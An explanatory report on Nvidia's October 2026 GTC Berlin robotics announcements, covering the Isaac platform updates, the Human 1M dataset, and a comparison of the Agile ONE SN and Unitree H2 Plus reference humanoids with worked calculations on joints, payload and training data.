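# Nvidia's October 2026 robotics expansion: the Isaac platform, the Agile ONE SN reference humanoid and the Microduck

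## What Nvidia announced in Berlin

Nvidia, the American company whose processors run most large AI models, makes Isaac, a platform for developing robots. Isaac consists of robot models, datasets, simulators, training tools and the software that runs on the robot. Laboratories and robot makers use it to get robot hardware to do a job. On 21 October 2026, at its GTC conference in Berlin, Nvidia added to nearly every part of the platform. The best-known new hardware is the Agile ONE SN, a human-shaped research robot from the Munich company Agile Robots.

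The conference ran from 20 to 22 October, with chief executive Jensen Huang's keynote on the second day, according to ComputerBase's *Nvidia GTC Berlin 2026*. Nvidia's release, *NVIDIA Advances Isaac Platform for General-Purpose Robotics*, covered finished software, unfinished hardware and other companies' products together, as did much of the press coverage. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, quotes from the release and links to it. *英伟达扩展机器人平台 人形机器人参考平台Agile ONE SN明年初上市* (2026), from the large Chinese news portal 凤凰网, is the most useful item-by-item account. The table below draws mainly on these two articles.

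Two families of Nvidia models, GR00T and Cosmos, recur in the announcement. GR00T models turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Cosmos models are world models, which predict how a scene will unfold, and developers use them to generate artificial training video.

| Item | What it does | Maker | Status on 21 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab 3.0 | Trains robot control programs in many simulated copies of a robot at once | Nvidia | Generally available |
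| SimReady Central Library | Supplies more than 2,000 robots and factory objects ready for use in a simulator | Nvidia | Available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face |
| Three workflows for the DGX Station | Give worked recipes for improving GR00T 1.7 by trial and error, training dexterous handling, and generating synthetic data with Cosmos and OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra | Nvidia | Released as open source |
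| Isaac OS | Connects models, sensors, controllers and motors while the robot runs | Nvidia | Introduced as open source |
| Human 1M | Records human activities on video from three angles, with hand tracking | Nvidia | On Hugging Face; full dataset only for partners in the Cosmos Coalition |
| Agile ONE SN | Gives research teams a common humanoid to work on | Agile Robots, with Nvidia's computer and software | Planned for early 2027 |
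| Halos on the Agile ONE SN | Links the robot's own safety functions to Nvidia's safety system | Agile Robots and Nvidia | Planned |
| Microduck | Walks on two legs; 25 cm tall, $399 | Pollen Robotics and Hugging Face | Another company's product, shown on stage |

This report describes Isaac OS more cautiously than Isaac Lab because news reports word the two announcements differently. *英伟达扩展Isaac机器人开发平台，推出人形机器人参考平台及新训练框架*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, describes Nvidia as "launching" Isaac OS but "formally releasing" Isaac Lab 3.0. 凤凰网 also uses "generally available" only for Isaac Lab. The difference may only be stylistic, but a team planning around Isaac OS would want to check what it can download.

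The Agile ONE SN is unfinished, and its maker is Agile Robots, not Nvidia. Zhaopeng Chen, the chief executive of Agile Robots, told Reuters in an interview that the company plans to build up to 2,000 of them in 2027 for universities and corporate research laboratories (*Germany's Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia*, 2026). KSL's *Nvidia's Huang hails Europe's AI potential, flanked by robot ducks* (2026) gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000, with production starting late in 2026. Rojas presents Berlin as the point at which Nvidia's humanoid programme moved from academic laboratories to industrial partners. That is true of the software, which factory suppliers such as ABB Robotics and Universal Robots use with their own machines, but less true of the humanoid, which Agile Robots (2026) describes as a robot for scientific research. Nobody has announced it for factory work.

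### How a robot learns to put a part in a box

Most of the items in the table serve a stage in a single process. The example of a robot putting a metal part into a cardboard box shows how the stages connect. A conventional industrial robot does this by following a script. An engineer stores the coordinates of the part and the box, and the arm moves between them. The script fails if someone moves the box ten centimetres.

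The newer method replaces the script with a policy, a trained program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Many times a second, the policy π takes in observations *o* (the camera image and the current joint angles) and a goal or instruction *g*, and outputs an action *a*, written as *a* = π(*o*, *g*). Training sets the numbers inside π, often billions of them, so nobody writes it by hand. Since the camera image shows where the box is, a good policy can follow the box when it moves.

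How hard the policy is to learn depends partly on the robot's body. A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move, usually one joint turning about one axis. An arm needs at least six to bring its gripper to any position at any angle within reach, three for position and three for orientation. Lowering a part straight down into an open box takes only four, three for position and one to rotate the part into line. A humanoid has many more. The Agile ONE SN has 31 in its body and another 20 in each hand, and software has to control all of them at every moment.

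Once the robot's body is settled, the team gathers examples. A person steers the robot through the job many times, often by remote control, while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. A policy trained only on these recordings would handle little beyond the one part and box they show. The team usually gets better results by starting with a general robot model, such as Nvidia's GR00T, which is a policy already trained on many tasks and often on several kinds of robot. Such a model has some basic ability to reach for a named object and close a gripper around it. Its training did not include this box, and perhaps not this arm, so the team adapts it to both by training it further on the recordings, a step the field calls post-training.

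The post-trained policy will still make mistakes. It may let go of the part too early or catch it on the rim of the box. Correcting these mistakes on the physical robot is slow and breaks things, so the team moves to simulation, a computer model of the robot, the part and the box that reproduces gravity, friction and contact. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and dropping a part does no damage. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the program gives a reward whenever the part comes to rest inside the box, and training makes the actions that led to rewards more likely.

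The team then runs the policy on the real robot, where it usually performs worse than in the simulator because simulated friction, lighting and motors never quite match real ones. Roboticists call this loss the sim-to-real gap. A layer of software synchronizes the cameras, policy and motors, and a safety system has to slow or stop the arm if a person reaches in. Finally, the team puts the box in places that are new to the policy and counts how many times in a hundred attempts the part ends up inside. The team uses the failures to decide which examples to record next, then repeats the process.

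Every stage depends on the particular machine. A reference design is a complete specification of body, hands, sensors, computer and software that different teams can buy, so that they all work with the same machine. If two laboratories report different success rates at the box task on different robots, they cannot tell whether the difference came from the method or the gripper. When NVIDIA (2026) presented its first reference humanoid in June, it gave the related reason that researchers were having to assemble hardware, data collection, simulation, training, evaluation and deployment from separate pieces. 凤凰网 reports the makers' claim that integration cuts the initial set-up of the Agile ONE SN from weeks to days, which customers cannot check until the robot goes on sale.

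### Why a chip company supplies robot software

Nvidia supplies the computing hardware and software on which other firms build their products, as it does in the rest of its AI business, according to Rojas. It does not sell finished robots. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robots* describes a "three-computer solution" in which one computer trains the robot's model, a second runs the simulation, and a third inside the robot runs the policy. Nvidia makes the processors for all three, which helps explain the business reason for this approach.

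Nvidia's free software therefore creates demand for the hardware it sells. A laboratory that downloads Isaac Lab needs graphics processors to run thousands of simulated robots, and one that post-trains GR00T needs more of them. Each robot that leaves the laboratory may then carry a Jetson Thor, the Nvidia computer inside the reference humanoids. Similarly, the three Berlin workflows are open source, but Nvidia wrote them for the DGX Station, a deskside computer with Nvidia chips. Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, wrote that Nvidia's early lead in processors and software for robot "brains" gives it a commercial interest in the success of European robot makers. The company says it has committed nearly $10 billion to Europe's technology ecosystem.

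Selling its own robots would also put Nvidia in competition with its customers. In a 2026 release, Nvidia named 1X, Agility, Boston Dynamics, Figure and NEURA Robotics among the companies building their next humanoids with its world models and simulation tools. Figure also makes Helix, which Rojas lists among the rivals to Nvidia's robot software. A robot maker can evidently compete with GR00T and still use Isaac and Cosmos, and Nvidia profits from such customers even when they compete with it.

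Jungco (2026), in *Nvidia, Unitree, and Sharpa Launch New Humanoid Robot for Physical AI Research*, interprets the June reference humanoid as a sign that Nvidia wants to supply the workflow and the reference hardware as well as the chips. Nvidia presumably benefits in part from habit, since a doctoral student who trains on a Jetson Thor and Isaac Lab is likely to ask for both in a first job. The argument for customers is that robot makers share the cost of a common base instead of each building one. Rojas suggests that this could make automation cheaper for warehouses and factories. That is plausible, but no prices support it yet, and Nvidia has not disclosed pricing for the wider GR00T updates either.

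### From Project GR00T to GR00T 2

Nvidia introduced GR00T in 2024 as a research initiative for humanoids. In November of that year, at the Conference on Robot Learning in Munich, the company made Isaac Lab generally available and presented six humanoid workflows under the name Project GR00T. Spencer Huang described the workflows in a company blog post, *NVIDIA Advances Robot Learning and Humanoid Development*. Nvidia announced the first open GR00T model, GR00T N1, in March 2025, alongside Newton, a physics engine for simulators that was still in development.

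At GTC Taipei on 1 June 2026, Nvidia presented its first reference humanoid, with the Chinese robot maker Unitree and the Singapore company Sharpa as partners. Unitree was to sell it late in the year. The Stanford Robotics Center and ETH Zurich were among the first institutions to sign up for it. Less than five months later, 凤凰网 listed Stanford and ETH Zurich among the institutions that had expressed interest in the Agile ONE SN.

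Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 on 9 November, nineteen days after Berlin, at the same robot learning conference, this time in Austin. Docca (2026) reported the announcement in *Practice Makes Precise* on the company's blog. The reinforcement learning workflow from Berlin was for GR00T 1.7, so a team that adopted it in October was using the older generation of the model before mid-November. Docca also lists Isaac Lab 3.0 as new in Austin, although Nvidia had already declared it generally available in Berlin. Because the company's announcements overlap, adding them up makes its pace look faster than it is.

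### The "ChatGPT moment"

In the Berlin release, Jensen Huang said that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is fast approaching". He had already said that the moment "is here" in *NVIDIA Releases New Physical AI Models*, the company's robotics release for the CES trade show in January 2026. The two statements contradict each other unless the phrase meant something different each time. On both occasions, Nvidia gave no test for whether the moment had arrived.

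When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, people with no training could ask one general system for almost anything in ordinary language and often get something useful back, even for requests nobody had prepared it for. A comparable robot would let someone walk up to it in an unfamiliar room, point at a part and say "put that in the box", and it would succeed most of the time with no recordings or post-training. The Berlin announcement is evidence that robotics has not reached that standard. Much of what Nvidia released there helps specialists adapt a general model to one robot and one task, which is necessary because the general model is not yet reliable on its own.

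Other executives in the industry have been more specific than Huang, though they too have something to sell. In Reuters' *Chinese ‘robot brain’ startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), the head of a Chinese company that develops robot models predicted that humanoids could complete most general-purpose tasks from spoken instructions as early as 2027, but that they would not be useful around the house until much later. That forecast is more useful than a slogan because it can be proved wrong. The chief of Unitree expects the breakthrough within one to two years, according to TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’*. In an interview with Tutova (2026), *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, Abhinav Gupta, a co-founder of the robot software company Skild AI, called the moment real but said it would arrive one deployment at a time. Skild already has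 hundreds of robots at work in factories. That is a real commercial achievement, but robots that a team fits to each site are closer to older automation than to ChatGPT, which did not spread one installation at a time.

The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* instead compares robots to GPT-2, OpenAI's promising but unreliable 2019 language model, and notes that they still struggle with simple jobs such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. The Berlin keynote fitted that comparison better than Huang's. Liang (2026) writes in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe* that the robot demonstration exposed limits in motion control, understanding instructions and stable execution. However, the robots on stage were $399 ducks, one of which needed extra prompting before it lay down, so the mishaps are weak evidence of what a research humanoid can do.

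## Choosing a humanoid body

A laboratory planning humanoid research on Nvidia's platform can choose between two reference designs. The Agile ONE SN combines a child-sized body from Agile Robots with two hands from the Chinese company Wuji. The design Nvidia presented in June combines an adult-sized body, the Unitree H2 Plus, with two hands from Sharpa. Both carry the same Jetson Thor computer and run GR00T software, so they differ mainly in their bodies, hands and delivery dates. The figures below for the Agile robot come from 凤凰网 and from Gasgoo's *Agile Robots and NVIDIA Unveil Agile ONE SN Humanoid Robot for Research* (2026), and those for the June design come from NVIDIA (2026).

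| | Agile ONE SN | June design with the Unitree H2 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.4 m | Nearly 6 ft (about 1.8 m) |
| Weight | 40 or 43 kg | 150 lb (68 kg) |
| Degrees of freedom in the body | 31 | 31 |
| Hands | Two WUJI Hand 2, 20 degrees of freedom each | Two Sharpa Wave, 22 degrees of freedom each |
| Arm payload | 3 kg | 7 kg rated, 15 kg peak |
| Highest joint torque | 140 newton-metres | 120 in the arms, 360 in the legs |
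| Sensors | Head camera that measures depth, wrist cameras, lidar, motion sensor | Wide-angle stereo head camera, wrist cameras, motion sensor |
| Planned availability | Early 2027 | Late 2026 |

凤凰网 gives the Agile robot's weight as 40 kg, and Gasgoo gives it as 43 kg. The lower figure may exclude the Wuji hands and cover only the Agile ONE S, the research body on which Agile Robots builds the SN.

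### What the joint count measures

Each body has 31 degrees of freedom, so the difference between the two robots' totals comes entirely from the hands:

- Agile ONE SN: 31 + 2 × 20 = 71
- June design: 31 + 2 × 22 = 75

Agile Robots also gives a total of 71, according to EconoTimes' *Agile Robots’ Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands* (2026).

The total is the number of joint positions needed to describe the robot's posture. If a policy controls every joint directly, the total is also the length of each action. The Agile robot's policy would then output 71 numbers many times a second, while a policy for an arm with six joints and a simple gripper would output only seven.

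Extra joints matter for learning because each one multiplies the number of possible actions. If each joint could only turn one way, turn the other way or hold still, the arm and gripper would have 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions at each moment, and the Agile robot would have 3⁷¹, or about 7.5 × 10³³. Training never has to try them all, because similar movements usually have similar results. Developers also use separate software to control some of the joints, which leaves the policy with fewer to command. Gasgoo lists whole-body control among the software on the Agile ONE SN, and software of this kind usually handles balance and coordinates the legs and waist.

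The number of joints is a much weaker guide to dexterity. A hand with four joints on each of five fingers, three to bend it and one to move it sideways, would have 20. Two more could help a lot if they let the thumb face the other fingers better, but very little if they were in the ring finger. Dexterity also depends on how far each joint turns, how hard it can push and how well the fingers sense contact.

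The number of joints a hand needs also depends on the task. A gripper with one degree of freedom can put a metal part in a box. Turning a screwdriver around inside one hand is much harder, because the fingers have to control its movement in three directions and its rotation about three axes without dropping it. A laboratory studying this task needs a hand with many joints, but the difference between 20 and 22 should not decide the purchase. A test of both hands on the same objects would be far more informative, but the published specifications do not include one.

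### Reach, strength and falls

At 1.4 m, the Agile ONE SN is about as tall as a ten-year-old. It can work at a table or a low shelf, but it will struggle to reach the upper shelves of an ordinary kitchen or storeroom. The H2 Plus is the better choice for experiments that involve spaces or equipment designed for adults. NVIDIA describes its body as suitable for "human-scale testing".

The payload figures also favour the H2 Plus, though they are hard to compare. Gasgoo describes the Agile robot's 3 kg as a maximum, so the fair comparison may be with the H2 Plus's peak of 15 kg, five times as much, rather than its rated 7 kg. Three kilograms is enough for a cordless drill, a saucepan or most small machine parts, but not for a full crate. A buyer should also ask whether the 3 kg includes the weight of the hand, because that would leave less for the load.

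Payload also depends on posture. Holding a mass *m* at a horizontal distance *r* from the shoulder takes a torque of *τ* = *mgr*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². If the H2 Plus held 15 kg at the end of an outstretched arm 0.7 m long, the shoulder would need 15 × 9.8 × 0.7, or about 103 newton-metres, to support the load. The arm's maximum is 120 newton-metres, so little would be left to hold up the arm itself. A 7 kg load at the same distance would need about 48 newton-metres. In experiments with heavy objects, the policy therefore has to learn to keep the load close to the body.

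The H2 Plus's size is a disadvantage when it falls. The energy released in a fall is roughly *E* = *mgh*, where *h* is the distance that the robot's centre of mass drops. If the centre of mass is halfway up the robot, the calculation gives:

- Agile ONE SN: 40 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 270 joules
- H2 Plus: 68 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 600 joules

The larger robot therefore hits the floor, or a person standing in the way, with a little more than twice the energy. The difference comes mostly from weight. The top of a rigid pole 1.4 m long reaches about 6.4 metres per second as it tips over, and a 1.8 m pole reaches 7.3, so the two robots' heads would land at fairly similar speeds. These figures are only a guide, because a real humanoid can bend its knees or put out its arms.

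The H2 Plus has an emergency stop on its remote control. The stop is useful when an arm is swinging towards someone, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so a stop that cuts power to the legs can make it fall.

Some laboratories would do better with a robot much smaller than either. *AGILOped* (Ficht, Denninger and Behnke, 2025) describes an open-source humanoid that is 110 cm tall and weighs 14.5 kg. One person can operate it without a gantry, an overhead frame that catches a robot if it loses its balance. The same calculation gives about 80 joules for a fall. Researchers studying walking or jumping expect many falls, and they can attempt riskier movements when each fall does less damage. The Agile ONE SN weighs nearly three times as much as AGILOped, so most laboratories will probably want a gantry or a second person for this kind of work.

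### Touch and distance

Both robots have touch sensing in their hands, which matters because a hand often blocks the camera's view of what it is holding. For example, when a robot pushes a plug into a socket, its fingers can cover the point of contact, but touch sensors can still detect that the plug has caught on the edge or started to slip.

The Wuji hands also have force control at 1 kHz, so the controller can adjust the grip 1,000 times a second. An object dropped from rest falls about 5 mm in the thirtieth of a second between two frames of ordinary video, but only about 0.005 mm in one millisecond. A hand that responds this quickly can tighten its grip before a slip becomes visible.

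A hand with touch sensors does not come with a policy that uses them. GR00T models work mainly from camera images and an instruction. A team could leave touch to a fast controller inside the hand, or it could train a model that takes touch readings as an input. Training such a model is an interesting research project and a reason to buy one of these robots, but it is extra work.

The Agile robot also has lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser light. Lidar makes it easier for the robot to map a room and avoid obstacles while walking, including in poor light. NVIDIA's specification for the June design does not list lidar. That design has a head camera with two lenses and a field of view 140 degrees wide and 102 degrees high. Comparing the two images gives an estimate of distance, though this works less well on blank walls and shiny surfaces.

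### The case for a standard body

A standard research body saves laboratories from building their own, an effort that is mostly a distraction for groups that study how robots learn. Bild writes in *I Am GR00T* that robotics laboratories often spend years and millions of dollars on motors, balancing software and custom hands before they can begin higher-level work.

A shared body also makes results easier to reuse. If Stanford trained a policy to fold a towel on the Agile ONE SN, a group in Zurich with the same robot could test the policy, or add Stanford's recordings to its own, without first adapting either to different joints and cameras. Steve Cousins, executive director of the Stanford Robotics Center, said the June design would let his students and collaborators create, compare and share robot behaviours on physical hardware. Humanoid.Guide's *NVIDIA announces Isaac GR00T humanoid robot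 reference design* interprets the early list of users as a push to standardise research more than an immediate commercial deployment.

That interpretation seems right, though Nvidia's partners and the press have also promoted the June robot for industrial work. GamesBeat's *Nvidia and Unitree release H2 Plus reference design for humanoid robots* (2026) describes it as capable of industrial tasks and quotes Jensen Huang on "useful work in factories, warehouses and logistics systems". Nvidia's own release has "for Academic Research" in its title, and in it Huang talks instead about discoveries that lead towards general-purpose physical intelligence. A buyer should treat the robot as a research machine.

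The main drawback of standardising is that results can become tied to one machine. A grasping method that succeeds nine times in ten with Wuji hands may depend on the length of their fingers or the friction of their skin. Someone has to try the method on another hand to find out, and researchers have less reason to do that when everyone they want to compare themselves with uses the same one. A common body also doesn't help researchers who work on the body itself, such as those designing a better hand or a lighter leg.

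Having two reference designs weakens the standard, because success rates on one are not directly comparable with success rates on the other. But the two robots share a computer and much of their software while differing in size, strength and hands, so a laboratory with access to both could run the same method on each and learn how much the result depended on the body. This would test whether a method is general better than a single design could.

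Nvidia says teams can use the whole platform or connect selected parts to their existing tools, and that researchers keep control of their robot data, training data and logs. These terms make dependence on Nvidia less of a concern. Humanoid.Guide suggests the flexibility to keep existing tools could matter as much as the hardware, because many universities already have their own simulation and remote-control systems.

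The reference design is open only in a limited sense. Nvidia calls the whole design open in its release, but the parts it specifically describes as open are software and models. Agile Robots supplies files in two standard formats, URDF and USD, which describe the robot's parts and joints so that a simulator can reproduce them. These files do not include instructions for manufacturing replacement parts. AGILOped is more open because it is an open-source robot that uses off-the-shelf motors and electronics.

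Laboratories can also buy a research humanoid that isn't one of the two reference designs. *Meet Booster T2*, a post by the robot's maker, describes a humanoid with an Nvidia computer on board, low-level access to its controls and compatibility with ROS 2, the software framework that many robotics groups already use. Nvidia also plans to support the Unitree G1, which many laboratories own. The cheapest way for those laboratories to try GR00T is probably to keep their G1 and wait for the workflow.

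### Has anyone measured the setup saving?

The most specific benefit claimed for the Agile ONE SN is a cut in setup time from weeks to days. EconoTimes reports Nvidia's claim that connecting the steps of development "could" save this much, while Gasgoo presents the saving as a fact. Neither they nor 凤凰网 report a measurement, the number of teams in any trial, the robot those teams had used before or what counted as a finished setup. GamesBeat made a similar claim for the H2 Plus in June, without any numbers.

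A team that receives accurate simulation files will likely save some time, because it does not have to enter and check the size, mass and range of movement of dozens of parts. It also does not have to write the software that connects the hands and cameras to the computer. These jobs can easily take weeks.

Either reference robot could save years over designing a humanoid from scratch, but may save only a few weeks at the start of a project over another finished humanoid that has good software. Three weeks is about 3 per cent of a two-year project, too little to make up for an arm that is too weak for the experiment. A useful trial would give several teams the same task, with some using the integrated package and others assembling their own, and record the time from opening the box to the first successful attempt.

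### Delivery and price

Agile Robots' plan for 1,000 to 2,000 research robots in 2027 appears to cover the ONE S and the ONE SN together, according to TechNode's *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (2026). The number with Wuji hands and Nvidia's configuration could therefore be lower.

A second figure of 2,000 is easy to confuse with this one. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*, reports that the company expects its new humanoid factory near Munich to produce around 2,000 units in 2026 and could raise that to between 4,000 and 6,000 in 2027. Most of the 2026 robots are presumably the industrial Agile ONE, since production of the research models is only due to begin at the end of the year. That is a lot of robots for a product that customers are still testing, and delivery figures would be better evidence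 than a forecast.

None of this coverage gives a price for the ONE SN. Humanoid.Guide's directory entry *Agile One* lists the industrial model as a prototype priced at $100,000, but The Robot Report wrote at the launch that the company had not yet specified a price. Even if correct, that figure would be a poor guide to the price of the ONE SN, which is smaller and has different hands.

The H2 Plus design was due first, but EconoTimes mentioned no deliveries of either reference humanoid when it compared them on 2 November, which is only weak evidence that there had been none. A laboratory that needs a robot for a project in early 2027 should get a written delivery date and price from Unitree before planning around the H2 Plus.

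TechNode describes Stanford and ETH Zurich as potential customers for the Agile robot, but neither has announced an order. NVIDIA was more definite about the H2 Plus design in June, when it wrote that both universities, the research institute Ai2 and the University of California San Diego "will use" it.

### From the research robot to the factory

Agile Robots began in 2018 as a spin-off from the German Aerospace Center. It specialises in force-sensitive handling, in which a robot measures how hard it is pushing and adjusts. Dotson (2026) reports in *Agile Robots raises $500M funding led by SoftBank at $8.5B valuation* that the company's Diana 7 arm, for example, has torque sensors in all seven joints. This experience is relevant to a humanoid that has to handle fragile parts.

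The company launched its first humanoid, the Agile ONE, for industry in November 2025. Agile Robots (2025) lists the robot's intended jobs as collecting and transporting materials, moving parts, tending machines, using tools and fine handling. Stanciuc reports that manufacturers including Audi are testing the company's latest systems.

Agile Robots says developers can transfer skills from the research robot to the Agile ONE. If this worked easily, a university project could become a factory product without starting again, but the differences between the robots make easy transfer doubtful. Humanoid.Guide's directory lists the Agile ONE at 174 cm and 69 kg, with 40 degrees of freedom. If that is right, a policy that outputs 71 joint commands cannot control it directly. The hands also differ, since the Agile ONE uses the company's own. Agile Robots built the Agile ONE around its own AgileCore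 platform and AI model, while the research robot comes with GR00T.

Parts of a skill could still transfer. A model that has learned to recognise a connector and choose where to hold it may need only some post-training to do the same with another hand. The recordings and the training method could also be useful. But the company has given no example of a skill learned on the small robot working on the large one, with success rates for both. Until it does, a laboratory should not pay extra for this feature.

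Agile Robots may also benefit from the research robots. Stanciuc writes that deployments in universities and laboratories can generate the real-world data needed to improve the machines. Chief executive Zhaopeng Chen says the quality of such data, battery life and weight distribution are unresolved problems. Buyers therefore have reason to ask who may use the data their robots record. Nvidia has said that researchers keep control of their data, but that assurance was about the June design.

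Investors expect the industrial business to grow. On 12 November 2026, three weeks after the Berlin conference, Agile Robots announced a $500 million funding round that valued it at $8.5 billion. The Japanese investment company SoftBank led the round, and Nvidia, Hitachi and T.Capital took part. The valuation is more than thirty times the €200 million in annual revenue that the company reported a year earlier, so it depends mostly on future sales. Agile Robots plans to use the money to expand in the United States and elsewhere and to add manufacturing capacity, which makes the 2027 production plan more credible. Nvidia is now an investor in the company that makes its reference humanoid, so its praise for the robot deserves the same caution as the maker's own.

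### Where the bodies and hands come from

Agile Robots said in 2025 that it would build the Agile ONE at a new plant in Bavaria and that it made all its robot hardware in-house. This suggests that the smaller ONE S will also be made in Germany, but the statement predates the ONE S, and the company may have different plans for it. The hands on the ONE SN are an exception to the in-house policy because they come from Wuji, a Shenzhen company that also lists an address in Beijing.

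China's Unitree supplies the body of the June design, and Sharpa makes its hands. Sharpa lists operations in Singapore, Shanghai and Mountain View, California. These business locations do not show where either hand maker has its factories.

Both reference humanoids, including the one with a German body, therefore depend on at least one Chinese company for a major part. A laboratory with rules about where its equipment comes from would need to check who makes the hands as well as the robot's brand. EconoTimes points out that two designs are not enough to establish who supplies Nvidia's humanoid work as a whole.

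## Gathering training data

Language models learn mostly from text that people had already put online for other reasons, but robots have no comparable store of data. A useful robot recording pairs what the machine sensed at each moment, such as camera images and joint angles, with the movement it made next. These recordings exist only if somebody ran a robot and saved the data. The internet has plenty of videos of people packing boxes, but they don't include the angles of the people's finger joints or how hard they squeezed.

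A team can fill the gap from four sources, and many projects mix them.

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steering the robot | Images, joint angles and commands from the robot itself | Situations the operator never tried; often touch | An operator and a robot for every hour recorded |
| Video of people | How hands move around objects in many real places | Robot commands and forces | Paying people to record, then converting their movements |
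| Simulation | Positions, forces and commands, all known exactly | Whatever the simulator models badly | Building scenes; computing |
| Video from a world model | Realistic-looking images of the robot doing new tasks | Commands, forces and any guarantee that the events are possible | Computing; filtering |

Steering the robot gives the closest match, because the recording comes from the machine that will do the job. Nvidia's tool for this is Isaac Teleop, which converts an operator's movements into commands the same way for real and simulated robots. It became generally available this year, according to *NVIDIA Launches Isaac Teleop at GTC 2026* (2026), a post by MANUS, which makes the tracking gloves.

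It is difficult to collect enough data by steering robots. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, estimates that recording as many hours this way as Nvidia has filmed of people would take decades. The time depends on the number of robots. One robot working 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to record 100,000 hours, but 100 robots would need six months. Recording a million hours would take 100 robots five years and require paying 100 operators.

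Simulation can produce more training data from a small number of recordings of an operator steering the robot. The pipeline in NVIDIA's *Physical AI Workflow* first generates extra simulated demonstrations from the operator's. In the box task, this kind of software can move the simulated box and shift the recorded reach to match. A Cosmos model then changes the look of the camera images, such as the lighting or the table surface. Because the arm's movement stays the same, the pipeline can pair the altered images with the original commands and use them to train GR00T. The resulting policy is less likely to fail on a new table, but changing the images doesn't add new ways to hold the part to its training data.

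### Human 1M

Human 1M, Nvidia's main data release in Berlin, includes three synchronised camera views and three-dimensional hand tracking, according to 凤凰网. O'Shei adds that the recordings include first-person video, head tracking and written descriptions.

Several views help because one camera shows only the direction of a fingertip, not its distance. A second camera gives another line of sight, and the fingertip lies where the two lines cross. A third can help when the object hides the fingers from one of the others. Accurate tracking outside a laboratory can take far more equipment. *Ego-Exo 3D Hand Tracking in the Wild with a Mobile Multi-Camera Rig* (2025) describes a rig with eight cameras that the person wears on their back, plus two views from a headset. Neither 凤凰网 nor O'Shei gives Human 1M's error in millimetres. A one-centimetre error would matter little when a hand reaches for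 a box, but it would spoil a recording of someone plugging in a cable.

The "1M" stands for about a million hours. According to O'Shei, Nvidia has released 100,000 of them on Hugging Face and withheld the rest. A university outside the Cosmos Coalition, Nvidia's partner group for its world models, can therefore download only about a tenth of the data.

Docca calls the public hours "open source", but neither Docca nor O'Shei names a licence, and the phrase alone doesn't establish whether a company may sell a robot trained on the data. A company should read the terms on the download page before training.

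Human 1M also competes with datasets that have clearer terms. *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a post by the data-labelling company Labellerr, reports that the start-up Build AI released roughly a million hours of first-person video in April under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. Build AI's previous release contained 100,000 hours from head-mounted cameras worn by 14,228 factory workers in Southeast Asia. The AI company Reka paid people to film their routines at home and published 10,865 hours under the same licence.

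Nvidia's public release is therefore a tenth the size of the largest open collection. Its advantage is the tracking, but that advantage may not last, because Nvidia also gives away EgoHand, a model that reconstructs hand movement in three dimensions. A team could try EgoHand on Build AI's factory video and get some of the tracking that Human 1M offers, though probably with larger errors than several cameras would give.

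### From a human hand to a robot hand

Developers still have to convert tracked hand movements into robot movements, a step called retargeting. EgoScale, a 2026 Nvidia research project, trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, according to MANUS. To retarget the movements, its developers marked 21 points on each human hand and converted their positions into angles for a robot hand with 22 joints.

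A common way to do the conversion is to choose the joint angles *q* that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖*pᵢ*(*q*) − *hᵢ*‖²

Here *hᵢ* is the position of point *i* on the human hand, and *pᵢ*(*q*) is the position of the matching point on the robot hand. The fit is never perfect. If the robot's thumb is shorter than the person's, the best overall match may leave a gap between the robot's thumb and finger when the person was pinching a screw. For the wrist, EgoScale uses the change in position and rotation instead of the absolute position, so the same reach produces the same numbers wherever the person was standing.

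The project then tested the model on a real robot with 22-joint hands. The tasks included unscrewing bottle caps, which takes more finger control than putting a part in a box. Pretraining on human video raised the average success rate by 54 per cent compared with the same approach without it. The results also depended on recordings from the robot, which the developers used to train the model after pretraining.

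EgoScale's developers also measured how the benefit grows with the amount of video. The model's prediction error on recordings that it had not trained on followed a curve of the form

*L* = *a* − *b* ln *D*

where *D* is the number of hours and *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of the data therefore lowers the error by the same amount, *b* ln 2, and lower error went with better performance on the robot. This gives a rough idea of what the closed part of Human 1M is worth. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 hours takes 6.6 doublings, while going from 100,000 to a million takes another 3.3. If the curve continues that far, which nobody can assume, the reserved 900,000 hours would bring half as much improvement as the first 100,000 did after the first 1,000. Coalition partners would have a real advantage, but much less than ten to one.

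Nvidia trained GR00T 2, the robot model it introduced in November, on the 100,000 public hours along with robot data. Docca reports an average success rate of 71 per cent across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95 per cent after five. Four more demonstrations of the exact task can therefore help a lot, cutting the average failure rate from 29 per cent to 5. Docca gives no figures for a version trained without the human video, so these results don't show how much Human 1M contributed.

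Nvidia has released a workflow called Video to Data, which teams can use to turn their own footage of people into simulated robot demonstrations. The simulation helps teams find and discard faulty demonstrations. For example, if retargeting a person's movements to the robot leaves a gap between its thumb and finger, the screw it is supposed to hold will fall.

### What a simulated object needs

Simulated demonstrations require simulated objects, such as those in Nvidia's SimReady Central Library, and a shape alone is not enough. To be useful in training, an object generally needs:

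- **Mass and centre of mass**, so that it takes the right force to lift and tips the right way.
- **Friction**, so that it slips from a weak grip and stays in a firm one.
- **Joints**, if it has moving parts. A drawer needs a direction of travel, an end stop and some resistance.
- **A collision shape**, the simplified outline that the simulator uses to detect contact. If the outline fills in the handle of a mug, no finger can go through it.

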